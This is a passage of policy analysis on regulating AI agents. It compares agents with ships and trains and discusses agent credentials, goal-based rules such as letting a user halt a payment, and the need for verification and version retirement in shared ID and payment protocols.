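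Agents also cross borders more easily than ships. A customer in Brazil might use an American company's agent, running on a server in Ireland, to order from a Danish shop. Like a port checking a ship's papers, the shop can refuse an agent without acceptable credentials, even if it has no power over the company behind it. Refusal works less well against someone who runs an agent on their own computer and makes it look like a person. No company monitors that agent, so reports from the people and services it deals with may be the only warning.

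Freedman's objection to freezing rules in place also applies to transport, and goal-based rules partly answer it in both cases. A rule for agents could require that a user can stop a payment within a second, without specifying the software. Regulators would still need to revise the rule as agents change, using shared evidence like the evidence the IMO hopes to get from its experience-building phase.

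Fast software updates weaken Collingridge's dilemma for the agents themselves, because a developer can correct overnight the kind of mistake that would take years to correct across a fleet of trains. Fast updates help much less with protocols that thousands of organisations share. Chan and colleagues give the example of the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks, which does not verify the routes that networks announce. In 2008 an internet provider trying to block YouTube in Pakistan accidentally took it offline worldwide, yet operators have been slow to adopt a version that can verify routes. Designers of a common ID or payment protocol should therefore include a way to verify messages and a date for retiring old versions before agents depend on it.
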